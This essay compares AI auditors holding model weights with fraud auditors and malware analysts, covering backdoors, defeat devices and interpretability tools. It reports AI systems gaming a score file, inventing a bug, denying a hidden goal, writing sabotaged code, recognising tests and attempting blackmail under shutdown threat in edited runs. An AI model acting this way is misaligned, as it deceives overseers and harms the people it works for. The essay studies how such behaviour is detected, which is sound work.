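# Does access to model weights give AI auditors an edge over fraud and malware analysts?

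## What fraud auditors, malware analysts and AI auditors each get to inspect

An AI audit is a structured examination of whether an AI system is safe, fair or honest enough for its intended use. The auditors often come from outside the company that built the system. Most of these systems are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers that training sets for these calculations are the model's *weights*. The weights and the *architecture*, which is the layout of the calculation, together determine how the model computes its output, so an auditor who receives both has, in one sense, the entire model.

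How much access to a model's weights helps AI auditors is disputed, and two older professions offer a comparison. Fraud auditors work from records that the suspect helped to produce. Malware analysts, who study hostile software, usually have the complete program but often still fail to understand it. An AI auditor with the weights seems to avoid the fraud auditor's problem but share the malware analyst's.

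NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that executives of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, pledged in September 2026 to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four research organisations whose staff would assess models from inside the company. Depending on the evaluation, they may receive model checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), source code and training data, according to an OpenAI statement in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

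The terms of access vary, though. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* says they may, among other things, query checkpoints, which is less access than holding the checkpoints themselves. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. A fraud auditor would ask for both kinds of access early on, and having the model weights would not provide either.

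### Ledgers, documents and interviews

A fraud auditor examines ledgers, invoices, bank statements, contracts and emails, and interviews people, to find out what happened inside a company and whether anyone lied about it. Suppose a purchasing manager invents a supplier and approves its invoices. The ledger shows a payment, the invoice matches the ledger, and the manager confirms both in an interview, but all of this evidence comes from the manager. To get further, the auditor looks for evidence the manager did not write, such as the bank's record of who owns the supplier's account. A cash payment may have left no record.

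### The complete program

A malware analyst starts from a *binary*, a program in the machine code that a processor runs, usually without its source code. If the programmer wrote "if today is the 13th, delete the files", the binary contains a few bytes that load a number, compare it with 13 and jump to another instruction. The comments are gone, and usually the variable names too.

The analyst can examine the program without running it (*static analysis*) or run it on an isolated machine and watch what it does (*dynamic analysis*). An analyst who ran this program on the 12th of the month would see nothing odd, but could still find the code that compares the day with 13 through static analysis.

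The analyst's copy contains all the code the program will run, unless the program fetches more over the network. The author's defence is *obfuscation*, which means rewriting the program so that it does the same thing but is harder to understand. A simple case replaces x + y with (x XOR y) + 2 × (x AND y), where XOR and AND compare two numbers binary digit by binary digit. Both versions give 8 for 5 and 3, but the second is harder to recognise as addition.

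### Weights, activations and gradients

A toy loan model shows what an AI auditor can inspect. The model takes an applicant's income and debt in tens of thousands of dollars, computes 2 × income − 3 × debt, replaces a negative result with zero, and subtracts 1. It approves the loan if the final score is above zero. Its weights are 2, −3 and −1. For an applicant with an income of $40,000 and debts of $10,000, the intermediate result is 8 − 3 = 5, the score is 4, and the output is "approve".

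The 5 is an *activation*, an intermediate value the model computes while processing one input. A *gradient* measures how sensitive an output is to a change in an input or a weight (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025, *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*). In the toy model, the gradient of the score with respect to debt is −3, so another 1,000 dollars of debt lowers this applicant's score by 0.3.

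Real models have the same ingredients, but too many for anyone to read through. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested lie-detection methods on four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights each.

An auditor with *black-box access* can only send inputs and see outputs. With the toy model, the auditor types in 40,000 and 10,000 and reads "approve". Much current testing works this way. According to NPR, evaluators pose questions or scenarios and analyse the responses. *White-box access* lets the auditor read, run and modify the weights and activations. In the toy model, the auditor sees the 2, the −3 and the 5, and can set the −3 to zero to see what the model does when debt no longer counts.

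*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) includes gradients and fine-tuning (further training on new examples) in white-box access and describes two other kinds of access. With grey-box access, the auditor sees some of the model's inner workings, which may include an internal score but not the weights behind it. With "de facto white-box" access, the auditor can run any computation on the model through an interface but cannot copy the weights. According to the paper, this allows every auditing technique that full white-box access does, so being able to copy the weights matters less than one might expect.

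Researchers differ on whether white-box access includes training data. Casper and colleagues class training data as "outside-the-box" access, along with source code, documentation and the developer's internal test results. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, count it as part of white-box access. Casper and colleagues' narrower definition is better for asking what weights alone are worth, because auditors can answer different questions with weights than with records.

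In an example from Dehghantanha and Homayoun, a financial firm deploys an AI assistant that begins to steer clients toward a fraudulent product. The company that supplied the model can test whether the behaviour comes from poisoned training data. The financial firm has the logs, the instructions and the documents the assistant looked up, but not the weights. An outside regulator sees only the harmful outputs. One possible cause is a corrupted entry in the document store, which would leave no trace in the weights. An auditor who suspected this would need the logs and, like a fraud auditor, would have to rely on records kept by the companies under investigation.

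Outside auditors seldom get this much access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes third-party access as often limited to black-box queries and dependent on the developer's discretion. Auditors also get little time. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, spending six days on seven questions agreed in advance. Goyal and colleagues note that the researchers could not query the main model involved and that OpenAI could redact their report.

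Developers' own teams may have full access, and some companies publish at least part of what an auditor would want. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) gives Llama 4, Qwen and DeepSeek as examples.

| Investigator | What the investigator holds | Where it comes from | What is often missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud auditor | Ledgers, invoices, bank records, interviews | Partly the suspect | Whatever the suspect never recorded |
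| Malware analyst | The complete binary | The attacker | Source code, names, comments |
| AI auditor with white-box access | Weights, architecture, activations for any chosen input, sometimes training data | The developer's training run | Logs of past use, much of the training history, a readable account of what the weights do |

### Backdoors and searches that nobody can finish

Much of the argument about weights concerns the hard case of a *backdoor*, which is behaviour hidden in a program or model that appears only on special inputs. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) give the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train its loan classifier. The company builds in a way to get any application approved by slightly changing the applicant's details, such as the last digits of the requested amount. This change is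 called the *trigger*, and the secret that lets someone produce triggers is the *backdoor key*. The company could use the key to make money by selling approvals. The classifier would still pass the bank's accuracy tests, because ordinary applications almost never contain a trigger.

The bank could in principle find the trigger by trying every possibility, but the search can take far too long to be practical. Suppose that only one string of 128 binary digits works. There are 2^128 candidates, about 3.4 × 10^38. A machine that tested a billion billion of them every second would need roughly ten trillion years to try them all, several hundred times the age of the universe.

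Computer scientists call an algorithm *efficient* if its running time grows at most as a polynomial in the size of its input. A method that took n³ steps to find a trigger of n digits would need about two million steps for 128 digits, which a computer could do in a moment, and doubling the number of digits would multiply the work by eight. Trying every string takes up to 2^n steps, so each extra digit doubles the work. For a program that looks for backdoors, the relevant input size is the size of the model's description.

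### Three kinds of edge

One investigator can have an edge over another by having more information, using fewer resources for each finding, or having an inspection method that is guaranteed to work even against a hider who knows it.

The simplest advantage of white-box access is more information. The white-box auditor of the loan model knows that the weight on debt is −3, while the black-box auditor sees only approvals and refusals.

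Two investigators can need different amounts of work to establish the same fact. Suppose both auditors want to know how much debt leads to a refusal at an income of 40,000 dollars. The black-box auditor can start with the range from 10,000 to 40,000 and keep halving it, which finds the threshold to the nearest dollar in about fifteen queries. The white-box auditor solves 8 − 3d − 1 = 0 and gets a debt of 23,333 dollars directly. The saving is trivial for a model with two inputs, but for a large model it might determine whether an audit is practical. False alarms also add work. If an inspection has a *false positive rate* of 1 per cent, meaning that it wrongly flags one clean model in a hundred, an auditor who inspects 1,000 clean models would carry out about ten needless investigations.

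A guarantee is harder to get, because the method must still work after the hider has studied it. An analyst who searches binaries for comparisons with 13 will catch the file-deleting program described above. But once its author learns of the search, they can write a version that computes 13 from two other numbers, which the search will miss.

An investigator can have all the information and still lack the guarantee. A loan program could put part of each application through a one-way function, which is easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse, and approve the loan whenever the result equals a stored value. An analyst can read every instruction and the stored value, and can see that some string of 128 digits will get a loan approved, but finding that string would still require the ten-trillion-year search.

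An AI auditor with access to the weights could have an information advantage over a fraud auditor, because the weights are the thing under investigation, while a ledger only records the activity that a fraud auditor investigates. A malware analyst already has the whole program, so any edge over malware analysts would have to come from using fewer resources or providing a guarantee.

### Who gives which answer

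Casper and colleagues conclude that white-box and outside-the-box access allow substantially more scrutiny than black-box access alone. Tlaie and Farrell agree, and liken black-box evaluation to doing biology without a microscope. Google took a different view in 2021 when it lobbied the European Union over the draft AI Act. According to Casper and colleagues, it claimed there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs.

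Goyal and colleagues find that some access matters, but that the returns can diminish and that more data and computing power can sometimes substitute for access. Other researchers study the question with *auditing games*, experiments in which one team plants a behaviour in a model and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is. A sceptic can point out that obfuscation often defeats malware analysts even though they have the entire program. Goldwasser and colleagues are the most pessimistic. They argue that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a backdoor can be *computationally undetectable* for certain training methods even to someone who reads all the weights, meaning that no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from a clean one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing.

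## The case for an edge over fraud auditors: weights compared with a company's books

A company's books record what the company did, while a model's weights are part of the mechanism that produces its behaviour. A manager can enter a fake invoice without changing what the company bought, but a developer who changes the weight on debt in the toy loan model from −3 to −1 changes which applicants the model approves. The developer can still misstate the weight in a report, but an auditor who has the weights does not need to rely on that report.

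The AI auditor can also create new evidence by running any application through the loan model and watching each step of the calculation. A fraud auditor can't repeat a past transaction to see whether the supplier delivered its goods.

Both advantages depend on the auditor having the weights of the model that customers use. A developer could hand over a cleaner version and claim it was identical, but that claim would be more evidence supplied by the party being audited. Comparing the two models' outputs on a few thousand inputs would catch a crude swap but could miss a difference that appears only on rare inputs. An auditor who copies the weights directly from the machines that serve customers doesn't have to trust the developer as much.

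### How a financial audit works and how fraud defeats it

An external auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's financial statements contain a material misstatement, roughly an error or a lie big enough to affect the decisions of someone who relies on the statements. Auditors usually test only a sample of transactions, which can easily miss a small fraud. If 20 of a company's 10,000 invoices are fake and the auditor picks 100 at random, the chance that the sample contains no fakes is about 82 per cent. Software could check all 10,000, but a fake invoice that matches a fake delivery note would still pass.

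Auditors therefore also use external confirmations, such as asking a bank how much money the company has on deposit. Under the Australian version of the standard, published by the AUASB, the auditor must control the process, including choosing whom to ask, sending the request and receiving the answer directly. If the answer passed through the company first, someone there could change it.

Even a well-run audit provides only "reasonable assurance". IFAC's *International Standard on Auditing 200* defines this as a high but not absolute level of assurance, because most audit evidence is "persuasive rather than conclusive".

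The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) has a separate standard on fraud, *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), which applies to financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. In it, the board warns that forgery is harder to detect when people collude, because collusion can make false evidence look persuasive. If one employee approves a fake invoice and another signs for goods that never arrived, the two documents support each other.

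Senior managers can do more damage because they can override the company's controls. A rule that two people must approve every accounting entry is little use if the finance director can tell both of them to approve a fictitious one. The standard therefore treats the risk of missing fraud as greater when managers commit it than when other employees do.

The standard requires auditors to investigate if something makes them doubt a document, such as duplicated serial numbers or a file edited after it was supposedly finished, but it does not require tests designed to find forgeries. Auditors must also test accounting entries, however trustworthy the managers seem, and make some of their tests unpredictable. Unpredictability helps against a suspect who knows the usual routine, but it does not guarantee the auditor will find the fraud.

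### How frauds come to light

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) regularly surveys fraud examiners about cases they have investigated. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases in which people defrauded the organisations they worked for. Tips exposed 43 per cent of the frauds, internal audits 15 per cent and management reviews 13 per cent. External audits exposed only about 2 per cent, less than the 4 per cent discovered by accident. Over half of the tips came from employees and almost a third from customers and suppliers.

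The survey is a poor guide to how well external audits work, though. Each examiner reported the largest case they had completed between January 2024 and September 2025, and had to be reasonably sure who was responsible, so the survey excludes every fraud that nobody discovered. Internal auditors made up 22 per cent of respondents and external auditors only 2 per cent, which may have affected which cases the survey collected. External auditors also look for misstatements that are material to the company as a whole, while the median loss in the survey was $104,000 and only 6 per cent of cases involved false financial statements. The finding about tips is harder to dismiss, because tips have been the most common method of detection in every edition since 1996.

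To estimate how much fraud stays hidden, researchers need a case where detection suddenly improves. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the audit firm that had approved the accounts of the energy company Enron. About a fifth of large listed US companies were Andersen clients in 2001. After Enron's fraud became public, these companies had to find new auditors, and journalists and investors examined them much more closely. The researchers counted only frauds that had begun before the scandal, so the extra scrutiny could not have deterred them.

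Their method compares the share of former Andersen clients with exposed frauds to the share of other companies with exposed frauds. Suppose the shares were 3 per cent and 1 per cent. If fraud was equally common in both groups, and the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at the former Andersen clients, normal scrutiny caught one fraud in three. If the extra scrutiny missed some frauds, the normal detection rate was even lower. In general:

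normal detection rate ≤ share exposed at other companies ÷ share exposed at former Andersen clients

Dyck and colleagues put this upper limit at 33 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 24 to 45 per cent. They estimate that about 10 per cent of large listed US companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

These numbers are uncertain. The limit ranged from 29 to 52 per cent depending on how the researchers measured misconduct. The fraud cases were allegations that companies settled out of court, so nobody proved intent. Suspicion of Andersen's clients might have led to more weak allegations as well as more discoveries, which would make the hidden share look too large. Still, even at 52 per cent, nearly half of the misconduct would have stayed hidden.

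### Wirecard's bank confirmations

Forged evidence got past the auditors of the German payments company Wirecard for years. Its auditor, EY, received a warning in 2016, according to The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023). Wirecard claimed that Citadelle, a trustee in Singapore, held €150 million for it in escrow accounts, but Citadelle's first reply did not match that claim. Wirecard's head of accounting told EY that the reply covered only "direct cash" and not "trustee cash", and that a second confirmation would surely follow. A senior finance employee at Wirecard later told prosecutors that they did not know what "direct cash" meant.

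Citadelle sent the second confirmation the same day, but emailed it to Wirecard. The rule about direct replies is meant to prevent this, although it would not have helped if the person replying was part of the fraud. Oliver Bellenhaus, a former Wirecard executive who was himself on trial, told a Munich court that he created fake Citadelle bank statements and balance confirmations in later years.

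Wirecard later claimed to have €1.9 billion in accounts at two banks in the Philippines, BDO and BPI. EY had seen statements from these accounts, according to Fortune (2020). KPMG, another accounting firm, carried out a special audit and could not confirm that the money had ever existed.

In June 2020, EY asked BPI to investigate the documents, and the bank replied within days that its supposed certificate was fake (Inquirer's *BPI, BDO decry fabricated docs on Wirecard claims* (2020)). ABS-CBN's *Wirecard slumps 40 percent as search for missing billions turns to Philippines* reported that BDO said its document was a forgery with fake signatures of bank officers. Wirecard then admitted that the €1.9 billion probably did not exist and filed for insolvency the same month.

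EY argued that even very robust audit procedures might miss such an elaborate fraud. This may be true of the fraud as a whole, but the auditor quickly learned whether the money existed once the banks replied. Wirecard's documents were statements about money held elsewhere, and the banks had their own records of what they held.

An AI auditor with the weights would not have to worry about this type of forgery, because the weights are not a statement about something held elsewhere. But while a fraud auditor can call a bank such as BDO to check whether an account exists, nobody outside the developer has an independent record of what a model would do on an input it has never received.

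### The Volkswagen defeat device

Volkswagen's diesel fraud is a better test of the claim, because the evidence was in software that controlled the cars. Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to breathe. Regulators measured these emissions in a laboratory by running each car on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen programmed its cars to recognise the test and reduce their emissions while it lasted. Regulators call such software or equipment a *defeat device*. Some malware similarly does nothing harmful when it detects a test.

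Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem without reading the software. They put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Their results, published in 2014, showed that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both cars met the limit in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit on the road.

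These measurements showed that something was wrong but not why. For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions. It admitted to the defeat device in September 2015, after US regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation.

Contag and colleagues (2017), in *How They Did It*, later worked out how the device operated by studying the engine's firmware, the software stored in its control unit. The firmware tracked how far the car had travelled since the engine started and compared this distance with upper and lower limits, which changed over time to follow the speeds of the official test. A car on the test rollers stayed between the limits, so the firmware kept emissions low. A car in a traffic jam would soon fall below the lower limit, and one on a motorway would soon exceed the upper limit. The firmware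 could then switch to settings that let out more pollution. The software's documentation presented this function as a way of controlling engine noise.

The researchers then built a tool that searched for the device automatically. They tested about 900 versions of the firmware and found a potential defeat device in more than 400 of them, covering eight years. Road tests on that many cars would have taken far more work. Having the mechanism therefore gave the researchers two of the three kinds of edge, more information and less work per finding.

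The tool did not provide a guarantee, because it searched only for a design that the researchers already understood. They also found a different device in the Fiat 500X, which reduced emission controls after the engine had run for about 27 minutes, longer than a standard test. A search for Volkswagen's distance limits would not have found it.

The order of events also weakens the claim that having the mechanism is enough. The software was in every affected car for years, but the first public evidence came from testing the cars in conditions that Volkswagen had not prepared for. The unpredictable tests in the auditing standard use the same idea. But this case does not show that reading the firmware would have failed, because the official test did not involve reading it.

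Firmware is also easier to interpret than weights. People wrote Volkswagen's device, so it contained recognisable limits and came with documents, even if they described it misleadingly. Training sets a model's weights without producing such documents. AI auditors can partly make up for this by experimenting on the weights directly, which is harder with firmware.

### What fraud auditors have that AI auditors may lack

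Fraud auditors can ask banks, customers, suppliers and tax authorities for their own records of a company's dealings, so a fraudster has to deceive or recruit these outsiders. AI auditors can similarly check a model's past behaviour if customers keep logs, but logs cannot reveal a backdoor that nobody has used yet, because it has left no trace outside the weights.

Fraud auditors also benefit from whistleblowers. Tips are the most common way of detecting fraud in ACFE's survey, but a tip requires somebody to know about the wrongdoing. If a developer's employees planted a backdoor, one of them could report it. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, legally protects some of these employees if they report serious dangers. If the hidden behaviour arose by accident during training, there might be nobody who knows to report it. Weights could be especially valuable in that case, because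 the auditor would have few other sources.

Legal penalties give people a reason not to lie to an auditor. ACFE found that organisations referred 54 per cent of cases to law enforcement, and 72 per cent of those referrals led to a guilty plea, a no-contest plea or a conviction at trial. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is small for a company that spends billions on computing. A fine might make a developer more careful, but deterrence cannot prevent a trait that nobody chose to put in the model.

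Finally, fraud auditors have a better idea than AI auditors of what counts as an offence. The IAASB defines fraud as an intentional act of deception to gain an unjust or illegal advantage. The definition is not perfectly clear in practice, and Dyck and colleagues quote a US court that said fraud "needs no definition". But they also say lawyers normally look for three elements: that there was a misrepresentation, that it was important enough to matter, and that it was intentional.

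US rules on defeat devices are more specific. They cover features that make emission controls less effective in conditions drivers can reasonably expect to meet, with exceptions such as protecting the engine from damage. Once investigators understood Volkswagen's software, they could compare it with those rules. An AI auditor who finds that a model behaves differently when it detects a test may have no equally precise rule to apply. The weights could help explain the behaviour, but someone would still have to decide whether it was a violation, a defect or acceptable.

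## The case for an edge over malware analysts: what can be done with weights

Malware analysts also have the whole program, so the case for an edge over them depends on whether experiments on a model take less effort or reveal more than experiments on a binary.

### The "white box" argument

Nora Belrose made a bold version of this case in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). She was then head of interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, at the research group EleutherAI. She called neural networks white boxes because people have "full read-write access to their internals" and can analyse and manipulate them "at essentially no cost".

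Her main example was *gradient descent*, the standard training method. It calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the model's errors, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces those errors. Suppose the toy loan model gives an applicant with $40,000 in income and $10,000 in debt a score of 4, but the correct score is 6. One step might change the weights from 2, −3 and −1 to 2.4, −2.9 and −0.9, which raises the score to 5.8. The income weight moves most because this applicant's income is four times their debt.

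Belrose argued that gradient descent is "almost impossible to trick" because its calculation includes everything in the network. A secret plan to kill people would not improve a model's ratings, so she expected training to make the plan less likely.

Belrose was comparing AI systems with human brains, though, which nobody can read or rewrite in this way. Malware analysts can read and rewrite every byte of a binary, but they don't have a gradient. Changing one byte can turn an addition into a jump to another part of the program, so an analyst can't improve a binary through thousands of tiny adjustments.

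Her argument is also about making a model behave well, while an auditor needs to find out how it behaves now. In a comment on a critic's post, Belrose said her argument holds as long as developers use "some kind of white-box optimization" to align the system. But gradient descent can only correct a behaviour that affects the model's outputs on the training examples. Suppose someone adds to the loan model a component that outputs 10 when the requested amount ends in 4471 and zero otherwise. On ordinary applications, the component is switched off and its weights have zero gradient, so training on them would leave the backdoor in place.

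Casper and colleagues argue more modestly that understanding a model's calculation could give auditors evidence that a failure is absent, although they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to analyze large models so thoroughly. They also argue that a finite number of black-box queries can reveal a failure but can't rule out others, and that a developer who knows the tests can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem.

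In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2025), the safety research non-profit FAR.AI describes training a model to use the word "incidentally" whenever it answered a physics question, and to deny having a hidden goal. The model denied the goal even under aggressive questioning and admitted it only when the questioner supplied a password. FAR.AI argues that tools that read a model's internals could find information the model never puts into words. An auditor could also have found this habit by counting words in the answers, but that would not work for a goal that had not yet affected any output.

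### Six operations and their counterparts

Malware analysts have close equivalents for much of what AI auditors do with weights. A *debugger* lets an analyst pause a program and inspect or change its memory. *Symbolic execution* treats the input as an unknown and works out which values would make the program reach a chosen instruction. *Patch comparison* finds the code that changed between two versions.

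| Operation on a model | What goes in | What comes out | Nearest malware technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning it | Weights, an input, any random settings | The same calculation again | Restoring a saved state |
| Reading activations | Activations for chosen inputs | An estimate of what they represent | Inspecting memory in a debugger |
| Editing activations | An input and a replacement value | The output after the change | Changing memory in a debugger |
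| Following gradients | An input and a target output | Changes to the input that move towards the target | Symbolic execution |
| Comparing versions | Two sets of weights | Differences in weights, activations and outputs | Patch comparison |
| Retraining | Weights and new examples | A modified model | Rewriting part of the binary |

### Rerunning a model

An auditor can run a model on one input, change a single word and run it again from the same starting point, so any difference in the output comes from that word.

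Malware analysts can do much the same by running a program on an isolated machine, saving the machine's state and restoring it before each test. Their job is slightly harder because a program may read the clock or contact a server, while a single pass through a language model depends only on its weights and input. But when a model works as an agent, its behavior also depends on things like the web pages it reads and the software it operates. Even rerunning a single pass may not give exactly the same result, because computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits.

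Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised another limit in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023). Some future systems may keep changing their own weights as they work, so the results of an experiment might not apply to the same system a day later. Belrose replied that researchers could include this learning in their experiments. That would help, but auditors would have to test many possible learning histories instead of one fixed model.

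### Reading activations with probes

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to detect a piece of information in a model's activations. To build one, the auditor collects the model's activations on examples that do and don't have some property, then fits the classifier to separate the two groups.

Casper and colleagues suggest using probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's activations, to check whether the model panders to users' political views. A black-box auditor could compare the model's answers to people who say they are liberal and people who say they are conservative, but could never try every conversation. If no classifier could use the activations to tell the two groups apart, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't pander, because it would have no information about users' politics to tailor its answers to.

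A probe's result is easy to overinterpret. The model may not use the information about the user's politics that a probe finds, and when a probe finds nothing, a more complicated one might still succeed.

FAR.AI hopes to use a model's internal signals to detect lies. It suggests asking the model a question such as whether it answered as the user would expect if they had full information, supplying the answer "yes", and testing whether that "yes" registers as a lie. FAR.AI says it is still unclear whether detectors can work on answers that researchers supply rather than ones the model generates.

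An analyst using a debugger can read the value 13 directly from memory, but has to find the right location first. A probe can find information spread across thousands of activations, but only if the auditor has chosen a property to look for and has examples of it.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Auditors can't just read the activations one by one, because an activation often has no single meaning. A leading explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more properties than it has activations by giving each property a pattern across several activations.

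Suppose a loan model has only two activations but tracks three properties of an applicant:

- Being self-employed adds 1 to the first activation.
- Having moved recently adds 1 to the second.
- Having a guarantor subtracts 1 from both.

A self-employed applicant produces (1, 0), one who has moved produces (0, 1), and one with a guarantor produces (−1, −1). These are easy to tell apart, but an applicant with all three properties produces (0, 0), the same as an applicant with none. If the properties can also vary in strength, (1, 0) becomes ambiguous too, because it could mean self-employment at strength 1, or self-employment at strength 2 with the other two at strength 1.

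The model can still work this way if applicants rarely have several of the properties at once. An auditor can use the same assumption to recover the properties. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that learns a set of patterns from many recorded activations and is trained to rebuild each recording from as few patterns as possible. Given (0, −1), it could return the patterns for "self-employed" and "guarantor". People or other models then label each pattern based on the inputs on which it appears.

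The method has several weak points. The rebuilt activations don't exactly match the originals, and the labels are guesses based on examples. Backdoors are especially hard because the autoencoder may never learn a pattern for a trigger that doesn't appear in the recordings.

Malware analysts don't face this problem in the same form when they read ordinary machine code. A program can pack several values into one memory location, but its instructions specify how to unpack them. Sparse autoencoders therefore help AI auditors reduce a disadvantage relative to malware analysts, but don't give them an edge.

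### Reading words from activations

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers published a tool for reading activations without needing a list of suspected properties. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the *Jacobian lens*, which turns activations into a ranked list of words. The researchers tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A language model processes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each one through a series of layers. The lens measures how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the final layer, both for the current token and for later ones. The effect depends on the text, so the researchers averaged it over 1,000 prompts:

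J = average of (change in final activations ÷ change in this layer's activations)

J is a large table of numbers called a matrix. To read a new set of activations, h, the researchers skip the remaining layers and use this average effect instead:

word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here "norm" rescales the numbers, W is the model's matrix for converting final activations into token scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If an activation pattern raised the score for "soccer" by 0.1 on one prompt, 0.5 on another and 0.3 on a third, its average effect would be 0.3. Averaging picks out patterns that generally make the model more likely to produce a word, even if it doesn't produce that word on a particular prompt.

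The researchers used the lens on cases from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one, the model had to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that contained the score. The word "manipulation" ranked highly while it wrote the false numbers. In another, it failed to find a bug and decided to invent one, and "panic" and "fake" appeared before any similar word in its text.

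These examples don't show how often the lens would catch misconduct or raise a false alarm. An auditor could also have seen the edited score file in the logs, without the lens. A more useful case involves Claude Opus 4.5, and the model's system card (the safety report Anthropic publishes with a model) also discusses it. A tester gave the model fabricated search results about Anthropic, and the model ignored them without saying why. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while the model processed the results, which suggested a reason its answer left out.

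The lens also produced a warning sign on ordinary requests. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a model that researchers had purposely trained in a way that led it to write sabotaged code. Even when the model's output looked unremarkable, the lens ranked "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud" highly at the start of its response. The lens showed nothing similar for an unmodified model. An auditor might therefore notice a tendency to sabotage without having to find an example of it, which would save a lot of work.

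However, the lens finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the model. The researchers also warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might not show up at all. Their experiments support this concern. When they replaced the internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French", the model named French as the language of a Spanish passage but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. A backdoor that training had made automatic might similarly bypass the patterns the lens can read.

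*Activation oracles*, introduced in 2025, are language models trained to take activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. An auditor could use one, instead of building a separate probe, to ask whether the activations suggest a hidden goal. The oracle's answer is itself a model output and may be fluent but wrong, so the auditor needs an independent way to check it.

The closest malware technique to these tools is extracting readable text from a binary, which may reveal a web address or an error message. That text is literally in the file. The lens and the oracle give interpretations instead, but they can give an auditor a rough description of what a model is computing before anyone knows how it does so.

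### Editing activations to test a cause

A suggestive word might accompany a behaviour without causing it. An auditor can test for a cause by changing the activations and seeing whether the output changes.

Anthropic researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The lens showed "spider", although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern, the answer changed from 8 to 6. The model had therefore used the animal's identity as an intermediate step.

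They used the same approach on a safety test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "threatening", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers wanted to know whether the model behaved well partly because it recognised the test.

*Verbalizable Representations* reports the results of removing the patterns for "fake", "fictional" and related words and running the test 30 times on each of six prompts. The share of runs in which the model explicitly called the scenario a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 of 180 runs to 13 of 180, or about 7 per cent.

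This is similar to forcing a Volkswagen to behave as though it were not on test rollers. An auditor with white-box access can test a model in a condition that is hard to create from outside, since even a better disguised scenario might contain clues. But the edit might have affected more than the model's recognition of a test, because a pattern linked to "fake" may have other uses. The model still declined to blackmail anyone in most of the edited runs, so recognising the test was not the only reason for its good behaviour.

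The unedited runs illustrate the risk of treating words as intentions. The lens showed "murder" and "assassination" just before the model's turn to respond, but the model never attempted blackmail. An alarm based on those words would have gone off even though the model passed the test.

With a debugger, an analyst can change the date in the file-deleting program from the 12th to the 13th and watch what happens. This is more precise than editing activations, because the program stores the date in a definite place. But a single type of activation edit can alter a broad concept such as "this is a test", whereas a program might check for a test in several unrelated ways, and the analyst would have to find each one.

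### Following gradients towards a trigger

Gradients can also guide a search for inputs that cause a particular output. Suppose an applicant has an income of $20,000 and debts of $10,000. The toy model gives a score of 4 − 3 − 1 = 0 and refuses the loan. The gradients are 2 for income and −3 for debt, so reducing the debt raises the score more per dollar than increasing the income. Cutting the debt by $1,000 raises the score to 0.3 and gets the loan approved.

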